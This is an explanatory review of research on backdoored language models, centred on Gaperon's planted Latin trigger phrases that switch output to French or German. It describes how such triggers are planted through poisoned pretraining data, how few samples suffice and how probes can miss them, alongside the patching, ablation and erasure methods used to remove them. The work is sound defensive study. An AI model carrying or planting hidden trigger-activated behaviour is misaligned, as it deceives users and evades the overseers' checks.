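# Can a backdoor trigger be removed from a language model without harming related abilities?

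## Backdoors, language identity and three tests of separability

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, usually a rare sequence of words. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. The triggered behaviour, called the payload, could be writing insecure code or giving an answer that safety training would otherwise suppress. Researchers who study the mechanism often choose a harmless payload, such as a change of language, partly to avoid releasing a dangerous model and partly because a change of language is easier to measure than harm.

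Gaperon is an open family of English-French language models whose developers planted the trigger phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" during pretraining. When the phrase follows an unfinished English passage, Gaperon continues in French, whereas a model without the backdoor would normally continue in English. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the version with 8 billion parameters and found an attack success rate of 98.9%, meaning that it switched to French on that share of triggered prompts.

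Gaperon also writes French for ordinary reasons, such as when the prompt is in French or includes a translation request. If the trigger works through the same internal mechanisms as ordinary French, removing the backdoor may damage the model's ordinary French too. If the two are separable, someone editing the model can remove the trigger and keep the ordinary French.

### The parts of a transformer

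A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three Latin words above make nine tokens. For each token position, the model holds a vector called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 entries. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are called neurons. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

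Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any layer represents many properties of the text at once. A property often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property holds. Each position has access only to its own token and earlier ones. Most of the experiments below therefore use the last position of the prompt, the only one with access to the whole input.

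### Tools for reading and changing activations

Activation patching identifies which component of a model carries a piece of information by running the model three times. In the clean run, the prompt contains the trigger, and the experimenter stores the model's internal activations. In the corrupt run, the experimenter destroys the trigger, for example by replacing its tokens with random noise, and the model stays in English. The third run repeats the corrupt one, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If the model then switches to French, that component carried information that mattered for the switch.

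Kulumba and colleagues put a number on this with the logit difference, the average logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the average logit of a set of typically English ones:

recovery (%) = 100 × (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the difference were +5 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupt run and +2 after patching, recovery would be 50%.

Ablation instead starts from a run that works and removes part of it, by setting that part to zero, replacing it with an average or corrupted value, or subtracting a direction from the residual stream. Whatever stops working depended on the removed part. Steering adds a direction, x′ = x + αd, where x is the activation, d the direction and α the strength, to test whether the behaviour appears without its usual cause. The two operations can coincide. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) uses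 the direction along which activations vary most over a set of parallel sentences, and a coefficient stretches or shrinks each token's distance from the average along that direction. A coefficient of −1 reduces the distance to zero, which makes the steering an ablation.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label such as "French" or "English" from the activations at one layer, without changing them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the classifier can find only the kind of signal that its training examples contained.

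Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to break an activation into interpretable pieces. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so an SAE learns a dictionary of directions much larger than the number of entries in the activation and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each h measures how strongly that direction is present. Most h values are zero. A feature is one direction together with its strength. An experimenter can ablate a feature by setting its h to zero, or steer with it by adding its d. The reconstruction is never exact, and Qian and Scherrer (2026) point out in *Language Defaults Before Content* that manipulating features cannot change whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

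### How ordinary models encode the language they write in

An influential early paper, *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), proposed that language identity lies in a set of neurons. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through LLaMA-2 and several other models, and recorded how often each neuron was active for each language. They turned each neuron's frequencies into a probability distribution over languages and computed its entropy, −Σ p log p. A neuron equally active for every language has high entropy, and one active almost only for French has low entropy. They classed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, excluding any that were rarely active.

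In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this procedure picked out about 23,000 neurons, mostly near the two ends of the network. The second layer alone had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that the bottom layers map different languages into a shared space and the top layers map the result back to the words of one language. English had only 836 language-specific neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages, possibly because English is the model's default.

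When Tang and colleagues set the French neurons to zero, the model's average score for French answers, judged by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.19 to 2.50. With random neurons switched off instead, the score was 4.22. Spanish fell as well, from 3.51 to 2.29. Tang and colleagues describe the damage as largely confined to the target language, and their measurements of how well the model predicts text mostly support this. But removing the French neurons harmed Spanish on that measure too, so the neurons are only loosely "language-specific" where closely related languages are concerned.

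The neurons can also be used to change the output language. LLaMA-2 often replied in the wrong language. Raising the activity of the correct language's neurons to its usual level increased the share of correct-language answers from 73% to 90% for French and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The neurons have this effect as a group, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many neurons that track the language of a prompt but none that controls the output language by itself.

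In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) traced language identity to a smaller set of components by looking at entries of the residual stream instead of neurons. Using only 50 sentences per language, they computed the average activation for, say, French and for English, and kept the entries where the two averages differed most. A variant needs no English sentences and compares a middle layer with the last one. In Llama2-13B, the same few entries stood out in successive later layers.

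To test whether these entries matter, they asked the models to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language" and overwrote 400 entries at a single layer with scaled averages for the language they wanted. In Llama2-7B, where 400 entries are about a tenth of the vector, the variant without English sentences produced the chosen language 91.1% of the time across five languages, compared with 72.3% for Tang's neurons. Among the outputs in the right language, however, the translations were worse, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 18.3 against 21.8. Overwriting more entries made the switch more reliable but the translation worse.

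Zhong and colleagues also found that the sets of 400 entries overlap between languages. French shares 143 with German and 152 with Spanish, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 39. Overwriting the French entries therefore also overwrites some of the German ones. The intervention also cut Llama2-7B's score on a question-answering task from 51.1 to about 20. Part of that drop comes from the task itself, since the model had to produce German, Spanish or Chinese answers to questions about an English text and could no longer copy them from the text, but the edit probably did some harm too.

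SAE features offer a finer division. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng et al., 2025) reported that ablating one language's features significantly reduced the model's abilities in that language but barely affected its abilities in others. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, applied the idea to unexpected code-switching, where a model switches to another language in the middle of an answer. It found that the Chinese feature grows stronger over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction from the residual stream just before the switch made switching rarer, while subtracting the English feature had little effect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the same rise in five models and the same selective effect of ablation.

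A feature that predicts an unwanted change of language and also helps to cause it is close to what one would want for a trigger. But the edit had to be large. Deng and colleagues think this is because the language is also present in earlier layers, which a change at the last layer cannot reach, and they warn that big edits, or edits at many layers, can harm other abilities. They switched to fine-tuning, with an added penalty whenever the features of an unwanted language rose above their usual level. This reduced code-switching by more than half in 23 of 30 settings, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Benchmark scores mostly rose or fell by a point or two, although Qwen3-8B lost 2.9 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

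The newest account, by Qian and Scherrer, concerns the order of events inside the network. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in another. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. The copied activations could supply the content of the sentence or only signal which language to write. To distinguish these possibilities, they also copied activations that could not contain the right content, taken either from a run on an unrelated sentence or from an average over many runs.

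In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the first effect appeared at layers 15 and 16, where a donor from a run with English as its target pushed the output into English. At these layers, an unrelated sentence worked as well as the matching one. The matching sentence began to do better at layer 17, where the matching donor raised accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test from 22% to 71%, while the unrelated donor stayed near chance. The choice of a particular language other than English came later, at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths.

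Qian and Scherrer then looked for these signals with SAEs. Although the early push towards English behaved like a single direction, no set of SAE features reproduced its effect. The later distinction between related languages was clear in the features, but changing the activation at the last position did not change the output language. So even in a model that nobody has tampered with, the features that best reveal the language may be useless for changing it.

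### Detection, suppression and preservation

Whether a trigger is separable from ordinary French is therefore more than one question. One is detection, which means using an internal signal to tell triggered inputs from all others. A feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French will pick out every triggered prompt, but also every ordinary request for a translation into French. For this reason, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) compares triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests as well as with random pretraining text.

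Suppression means stopping the payload when the trigger is present. The usual measure, the fall in the attack success rate, is weak evidence on its own because a model that produces only gibberish also fails to produce the French payload.

Preservation means that benign abilities survive the same intervention. For the French trigger, these include continuing a French text, translating into French on request and writing coherent English. Any loss of these abilities is collateral damage. For code-switching, Deng and colleagues combine the last two demands into one problem, which is to make unwanted switches as rare as possible subject to Dist(L, L*) < ε, where L is the original model, L* is the edited one, and Dist is the change in benchmark scores. The usefulness of this constraint depends almost entirely on which benchmarks are included. English benchmarks would reveal little about damage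 to French, and Tang's result for Spanish suggests that it would be unwise to test French alone.

Crude methods pass one test easily. A filter that searches prompts for the three Latin words finds the trigger every time it appears verbatim, but doesn't change the model. An edit that left the model unable to use French would suppress the payload completely, but would also make it useless for half its purpose. The Gaperon experiments show several less obvious failures.

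Antoun and colleagues found SAE features in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs that were reliably active on triggered prompts, but ablating those features rarely stopped the model from switching to French. They call a feature a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the switch or adding it produces French without the trigger.

An intervention can also suppress a trigger without preserving related abilities. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the French trigger at any layer by corrupting the activation at the last position of the prompt, but the model then sometimes produced nonsense. They saw this in a qualitative review of outputs and did not measure the damage to natural French at scale, so its size is unknown.

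A backdoor can be suppressed even where a detector misses it, at least for one kind of detector. In the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, linear probes trained on ordinary sentences classified the triggered activations as English, so an auditor relying on the probes would have found nothing there to remove. Yet corrupting those same activations stopped the switch to French.

### An older meaning of separability

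Earlier work on backdoors used "latent separability" differently, to mean the assumption that poisoned training samples, which an attacker has inserted, form a cluster in the model's activation space separate from the clean samples. Two defences from 2018 and 2019 rely on this assumption. The spectral signatures method flags samples that stand out along the direction in which a class's activations vary most, and activation clustering divides each class's activations into groups and checks for a suspicious one. If the assumption holds, a defender can remove the poisoned samples and retrain the model. Later work showed that it does not always hold.

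A backdoor may be separable in one sense but not the other. Poisoned samples might form a neat cluster while the resulting backdoor runs through components that the model needs for ordinary French. The defender could then find the poison but not remove the behaviour without harming the model's French. Even detection, the older sense of separability, may fail. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that if backdoors from pretraining operate through a model's normal machinery, methods that look for abnormal activations can miss them. They did not test the clustering defences, but they warn that simply ablating the components involved could degrade the model's general capabilities.

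## Why a trigger may share a representation, and what removing it costs

Lasnier and colleagues' warning about ablation matters only if the trigger depends on components that ordinary French also needs. In Gaperon it partly does, because some attention heads that respond to the trigger also help set the output language. This kind of overlap has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. They imply different things about where in the network the overlap should lie and how much harm removing the trigger would do.

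### Four explanations of overlap

The simplest explanation for a shared representation is that the payload is something the model can already do. Whether the Latin trigger or a French prompt makes Gaperon continue in French, the model has to raise the scores of the same French tokens through the same final matrix, so the last steps must be shared. Recognising "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is of no use for ordinary French, so the early steps could be entirely separate. Overlap should therefore grow towards the output. This explanation does not determine how early the two routes merge, which matters a great deal to a defender because an edit before the merge could in principle disable the trigger without affecting ordinary French.

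Another explanation is that reusing existing components is easier to learn. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and connecting a trigger to components that already produce French should take a smaller change than building a second set. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of the entities in a text. The circuit, or set of components that does the task, persisted in three fine-tuned models and worked the same way, with some additional components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found something similar for a task in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing components and added others that copied them.

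Those results may depend more on the tasks chosen than on how models learn in general. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier work used tasks the model already did well, in one case with about 98% accuracy, so fine-tuning could do little except strengthen existing circuits. On tasks where the models started out poor, new circuits emerged, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves. A language trigger could plausibly combine the two patterns by adding a new connection to existing French components. If models reuse components because that is easier than building new ones, a backdoor added after a model has learned French should share more with ordinary French than one learned alongside it. Gaperon's trigger was present from pretraining, so the fine-tuning results may not apply to it.

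The third explanation is lack of space. A residual stream with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents many more properties than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how small networks cope with this problem. Their networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tried to recover the list:

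x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they occurred. When they were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

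The price of superposition is interference, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues show the trade-off with an expression for the error of a version without the ReLU:

error ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance, and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Representing more features lowers the first sum, and overlap between their directions raises the second. Extra features are never worth the interference without the ReLU, but they can be with it because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU filters out small errors.

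A trigger is an extremely rare feature, so under superposition its direction should overlap with many others, including ones unrelated to French. The overlap between unrelated features should be tiny, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. If the cosine between the trigger and French were 0.4, superposition alone would be a poor explanation.

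In the toy models, features that always occurred together had directions at right angles where there was room. Where there was less room, they lay side by side, and in the tightest cases the network merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. It isn't obvious which case fits the trigger. The feature "about to write French" accompanies every successful trigger, but also occurs very often without one. The feature "the text so far is French" would hardly ever accompany the trigger if the poisoned passages were in English up to the trigger. So the same theory could predict a positive overlap with one French feature and a negative overlap with another. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

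The last explanation is the amount of training data in the target language. A model trained on little German has few German components for a trigger to reuse. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found, again in toy models, that more frequent features tend to be better represented. Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training tokens, and their preliminary experiments on its German trigger were too noisy to interpret. Lasnier and colleagues also cite the large amount of French data to explain why ablation affects the French and German triggers differently.

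This explanation's implications for removal are less clear. More French training data gives the model more French components that the trigger can reuse, but some of these may be spare, so that losing a few shared ones does little harm. Comparing French with German in one model family can't settle this, since the two languages differ in more than the amount of training data. A better test would plant the same French trigger in several models trained on different amounts of French.

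### What the number of poisoned documents shows

The small amount of poison a backdoor needs might be evidence about whether its trigger reuses an existing representation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded random tokens, so that a successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

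Their next trigger, which switches the output from English to German, was much closer to Gaperon's. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining for 300 steps on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Again, the attack success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. The model also continued in English when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead of the trigger.

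A few hundred training steps on mostly clean data can hardly have taught Pythia German. The backdoor must have used German that the model had already learned, and to that extent the result supports reuse. But this would be true of any quickly learned language switch, whether the trigger joined the German components in the middle layers or only at the output.

The near-constant number of poisoned samples needed is even weaker evidence for reuse. It shows that adding clean data does not much reduce the effect of the poisoned samples. The number would also be constant if a model had to build a separate circuit for each backdoor and doing so took a fixed number of training updates. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack depends on the number of consecutive updates on poisoned data, because it needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained many of them. The gibberish payload also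 complicates the argument for reuse. Nobody would expect a model to have practised producing gibberish, yet this attack depended on the number of poisoned samples in the same way as the one that made the model switch to German.

Souly and colleagues' main experiments measure only behaviour, so they can't locate any overlap in representations. A more informative experiment would compare the number of samples needed for payloads a model can already produce with the number needed for payloads it would have to learn. Souly and colleagues leave whether more complex behaviours need more data to future work.

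In the poisoning experiments, a model trained on the same clean data without the poison would have about the same ability in German and no backdoor. Some change to the poisoned model's weights would therefore remove the backdoor with little harm to its German, however much the two overlap inside the model. Finding that change is difficult without the clean model.

### The geometry of deleting a direction

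Most removal methods look for something much simpler than a whole new set of weights, such as a single direction to delete. Suppose that at some layer the trigger adds a multiple of a unit vector t to the residual stream h, and ordinary French adds a multiple of a unit vector f. Let c = t·f be the cosine of the angle between them. The obvious edit subtracts everything that lies along t:

h′ = h − (h·t)t

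The edited activation has no component along t. But if c isn't zero, ordinary French also lies partly along t, so the edit damages French too. An activation h = af, which contains French of strength a and no trigger, becomes a(f − ct), and its component along f falls from a to a(1 − c²). French keeps 84% of its original component at c = 0.4 and 36% at c = 0.8.

For a two-dimensional example, let t = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 0.6), so c = 0.8. A French signal of strength 10 is the vector (8, 6). Removing the component along t leaves (0, 6), whose component along f is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

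These figures describe how much signal is lost to later components that respond to f, which is not quite the same as how much information is lost. The vector (0, 6) still distinguishes French from no French, so a newly trained classifier could use it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers trained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. In a language model, however, the choice of projection matters because the later layers normally are not retrained, and their weights suit the original signal.

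An oblique projection avoids the loss. It still subtracts a multiple of t, but it uses a different vector, u, to decide how much to subtract:

h′ = h − (h·u)t, with u = (t − cf)/(1 − c²)

This works because u·t = 1 and u·f = 0, so the edit removes the trigger completely without changing the French component. In the example, u = (1, −1.33). French of strength 10 plus a trigger of strength 5 gives (8, 6) + (5, 0) = (13, 6). The dot product with u is 13 − 8 = 5, so the edit subtracts (5, 0) and leaves (8, 6), the original French.

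The drawback is that the edit can amplify noise. It can lengthen other parts of the activation by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − c²), which is also the length of u. At c = 0.8 this is 1.67. In the example, the edit turns a stray component (0, 1), at right angles to the trigger, into (1.33, 1), a false French signal that is 1.67 long and points exactly along f.

| Cosine c | French left along f, ordinary deletion | French left along f, oblique projection | Largest magnification of noise, oblique projection |
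|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 100% | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 100% | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 3.20 |

Even when the two directions overlap, some linear edit can delete one and leave the other untouched, unless they lie on the same line (c equal to 1 or −1). At c = 0.95 the magnified noise might well make that edit useless, but at c = 0.4 the noise grows only slightly.

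The larger problem is that the oblique projection requires knowing both directions. To estimate t, a defender needs examples of the trigger taking effect, and someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have them. Even f may be hard to find. Kulumba and colleagues estimated it in Gaperon-8B from pairs of French and English sentences, but at layers 16 to 29 the differences between the pairs didn't give a stable direction. French may also occupy several directions. The edit would then have to protect all of them, and c would be the cosine between t and the nearest combination of them, which is at least as large as the cosine between t and any one of them.

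### When orthogonal directions still interact

If c = 0, the two projections are identical, and deleting t leaves f intact. Even so, a trigger at right angles to French is not necessarily safe to remove.

A later neuron might respond to both directions, with output ReLU(h·f + h·t − 1). Suppose that in ordinary French text h·f is always 1, while h·t is +1 half the time and −1 the other half because other features in superposition lie partly along t. The average French activation vector then has no component along t, the trigger's direction. The neuron outputs 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5. Deleting t leaves h·f and the average French activation vector unchanged, but the neuron now receives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 every time and never activates on ordinary French.

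This example depends on the ReLU, because without it the neuron's average output would be zero both before and after the edit. If ordinary French activations never had a component along t, the deletion would leave them unchanged and could not affect any later computation on French. A low average cosine doesn't show that every activation lacks this component, so an experimenter has to look at how individual French activations vary along t.

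Steering away from the trigger is riskier than deleting it, because steering subtracts the same amount from every input. For the same neuron, a French activation with h·f = 1.5 and h·t = 0 gives an output of 0.5. Deleting t leaves that output unchanged, but subtracting 2t brings the total to −1.5, and the output falls to zero.

This matters for Gaperon-8B because its last MLP is nonlinear and turns both the trigger signal and ordinary French into French logits. Kulumba and colleagues describe the two signals as "orthogonal in representation but effectively entangled in its downstream effects", and leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from that of French. To find out, one has to make the edit, run the rest of the network and test the French that comes out, because a cosine at one layer isn't enough to settle the question.

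### Least-squares concept erasure

The formulas above take t and f as given. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts from labelled examples instead. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, removes a labelled concept from a set of activations while changing them as little as possible. For a backdoor, the label could be whether the prompt contains the trigger.

The guarantee concerns linear classifiers. After the edit, none of them can predict the label better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss function, a class that includes the usual ones for training classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. For a trigger, the edit therefore has to make the averages of triggered and untriggered prompts coincide. Many edits would do this, and LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared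 change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The method first subtracts the average activation, μ, from the activation. It then applies a whitening matrix, W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening of that part. The method then subtracts the result from the original activation.

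With only two classes, LEACE is an oblique projection of the form above, apart from the centring. It deletes the direction t, which is the difference between the two class averages. The vector u = Σ⁻¹t/(t·Σ⁻¹t) sets how much to subtract, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This choice of u keeps the total change small but doesn't take French into account. LEACE leaves f untouched only if t and f are at right angles after whitening.

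LEACE can still preserve most of natural French's component along f in favourable conditions. Suppose that, apart from the trigger itself, the variance of the activations is ten times as large along f as in any perpendicular direction. Changing French would then add a lot of squared error, so LEACE mostly avoids it. At c = 0.8, natural French keeps about 85% of that component, compared with 36% under ordinary deletion. This protection disappears if the examples contain little French, so a defender using LEACE should fit it on data with plenty of ordinary French.

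The choice of labels matters just as much. If the two classes are English prompts with and without the trigger, only the triggered prompts contain the Latin phrase and only they are about to continue in French. The difference between the class averages mixes these two properties, so LEACE would erase both. Adding ordinary requests for French to the untriggered class would help separate the trigger from its effect.

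In Belrose and colleagues' own tests, the edits were small compared with those of earlier methods. When they removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from one layer. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, deleted 360 dimensions over twenty rounds and still left some of the information behind.

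Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can compute it again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer. They fitted each edit with the earlier ones already in place, since an edit changes all the activations that follow. Removing part-of-speech information this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions left the error at 0.69, and SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. In the largest Pythia model, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 from predicting with word frequencies alone.

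They interpret the increase as evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, and they attribute the difference between LEACE and SAL to collateral damage from SAL. The second conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out collateral damage from LEACE. They call for tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech, and a trigger would be a good candidate.

The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. If untriggered prompts all had the value 0 along some direction and triggered prompts had +1 or −1 equally often, the averages would match, but an MLP could detect the trigger from the size of the number. Some linear signals can also remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one group above another when their averages are equal. If triggered prompts had the value +1 three times in four and −3 otherwise, their average would also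 be 0, but they would score higher than untriggered prompts 75% of the time. Most importantly, the guarantee only covers what a classifier can predict from the activations, so one still has to test whether the model stops writing French after the trigger.

Holstege and colleagues add the protection for related abilities that LEACE lacks. Their method, SPLICE, removes one concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second label exactly the same. It generalizes the oblique projection above and also fails if the two concepts lie along the same direction. They tested it on sentences about people's jobs, aiming to remove gender stereotypes ("plumber") from Llama models but keep factual information about gender ("waitress"). They measured how much each kind of information raised the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, LEACE and SPLICE both removed most of the effect of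 stereotypes, reducing it from a factor of 3.59 to about 0.8. The factual effect fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE.

SPLICE thus preserved more of the wanted information than LEACE, but preserving the covariance did not preserve the behaviour in either model. These edits were also made at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. An edit to Gaperon-8B would probably have to work in those middle layers to stop the trigger signal before the last MLP turns it into French.

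## Attention heads shared by triggers and output language in Gaperon

How much harm deleting a trigger does depends on how much the trigger and ordinary French rely on the same parts of the model. Gaperon is well suited to measuring this because its developers documented the backdoors and released the models, the training data and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. Researchers therefore know what the triggers are and how the models learned them.

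### The models and their triggers

Gaperon is a family of language models from Inria, a French public research institute. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models of three sizes. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, although later papers call it Gaperon-1B. Depending on the training phase, English made up 54% to 65% of the training tokens and French 24% to 39%, with computer code making up the rest. German wasn't an intended language. Antoun and colleagues put its share below 1%, as do Kulumba and colleagues.

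| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Training tokens | French trigger success | German trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1B | 16 | 512 | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 40 | 1,280 | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Each model has two triggers of three Latin words each: "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The second switches the output from English to German. The trigger sequences came from a collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute. To plant them, Godey and colleagues mixed 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger into the pretraining data. They spread the samples over the whole training run and trained each model on every sample once.

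A poisoned sample is English text that changes language partway through. One sample announces a meeting for broadband providers and lists the invited groups in English up to "foundations". The trigger follows, and the list continues in French with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires, bibliothèques". The models therefore learned to write French after English text in which the trigger was the only cue to switch.

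Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 web documents newer than the training data, and the table shows the results. The three models were trained on the same poisoned samples mixed with very different amounts of clean text. Gaperon-8B had twice as many training tokens as Gaperon-24B, so poisoned samples made up half as large a share of its data, yet its success rates are less than a percentage point lower. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. The German rates are high for models trained on so little German, but the test measures only whether the output changes language, not how good the German is.

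So far, the evidence on how a language trigger from pretraining works inside a model comes almost entirely from Gaperon. *Apertus* (2025) describes another open model family that could provide a comparison. According to Antoun and colleagues, its pretraining data include a trigger meant to produce responses in German. But the data contain only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and in early tests Antoun and colleagues found no reliable triggering in the released models. They suspect that there were too few examples, which is plausible because Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor also failed with 100 poisoned documents. Gaperon's models were trained on 256 times as many poisoned examples per trigger as Apertus.

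### Ranking the heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied whether the attention heads that respond to these triggers are the same ones that set the output language in ordinary text. They first released the study as *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They later revised it under a slightly longer title, giving lower figures for the overlap between the two sets of heads and adding an ablation test.

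They began with 1,000 English passages, again from web text newer than Gaperon's training data. They split each passage into a context and a continuation after 20 to 100 words, then had another language model, Qwen3-32B, translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each trigger, they made up ten fake ones with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. Comparing a real trigger with a fake one controls for the effect that any odd phrase of that length might have on the model.

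To find the trigger heads, they used activation patching. The clean input was an English context followed by the real trigger, and the corrupt input was an English context followed by a fake one. They then patched one head at a time and measured the change in the log probability of y, the first token of the continuation in French or German:

Δ = log p(y | corrupt input, one head patched) − log p(y | corrupt input)

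If patching a head raised the probability of the right French token from 1% to 4%, Δ would be log 4, or about 1.39. A large Δ means the head's output contains something that the real trigger supplies and the fake one doesn't.

The replacement was the head's average output over all prompts with the real trigger, rather than its output on the matching clean prompt. An average over 1,000 passages contains little information about any one of them. A head should therefore score high if it does the same thing after every trigger, and low if it only helped to predict the next word of a particular passage.

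The search for language heads involved no triggers. The context was in the target language in the clean input and in English in the corrupt input. For both inputs, y was the first token of the target-language continuation. Lasnier and colleagues again patched in each head's average clean output, and did this for all four languages, including Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger. They ended up with one ranking of heads per trigger and one per language, and kept the top ten heads of each because no more than about ten stood out in any ranking.

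### Counting the shared heads

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of different members they have altogether. If two sets of ten heads have X in common, there are 20 − X different heads in total, so

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = X / (20 − X)

The index makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Two sets of ten that share half their members score 5/15, or 0.33, not 0.5.

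The index between each trigger's heads and the heads of its target language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the model and the language. With ten heads in each set, this means that three to six were shared (3/17 to 6/14). The first version of the paper gave the upper end as 0.66, or eight shared heads, but Lasnier and colleagues lowered it to 0.43 in the revised abstract.

| Sets compared | Model | Jaccard index | Shared heads out of 10 |
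|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and its target language | all three | 0.18 to 0.43 | 3 to 6 |
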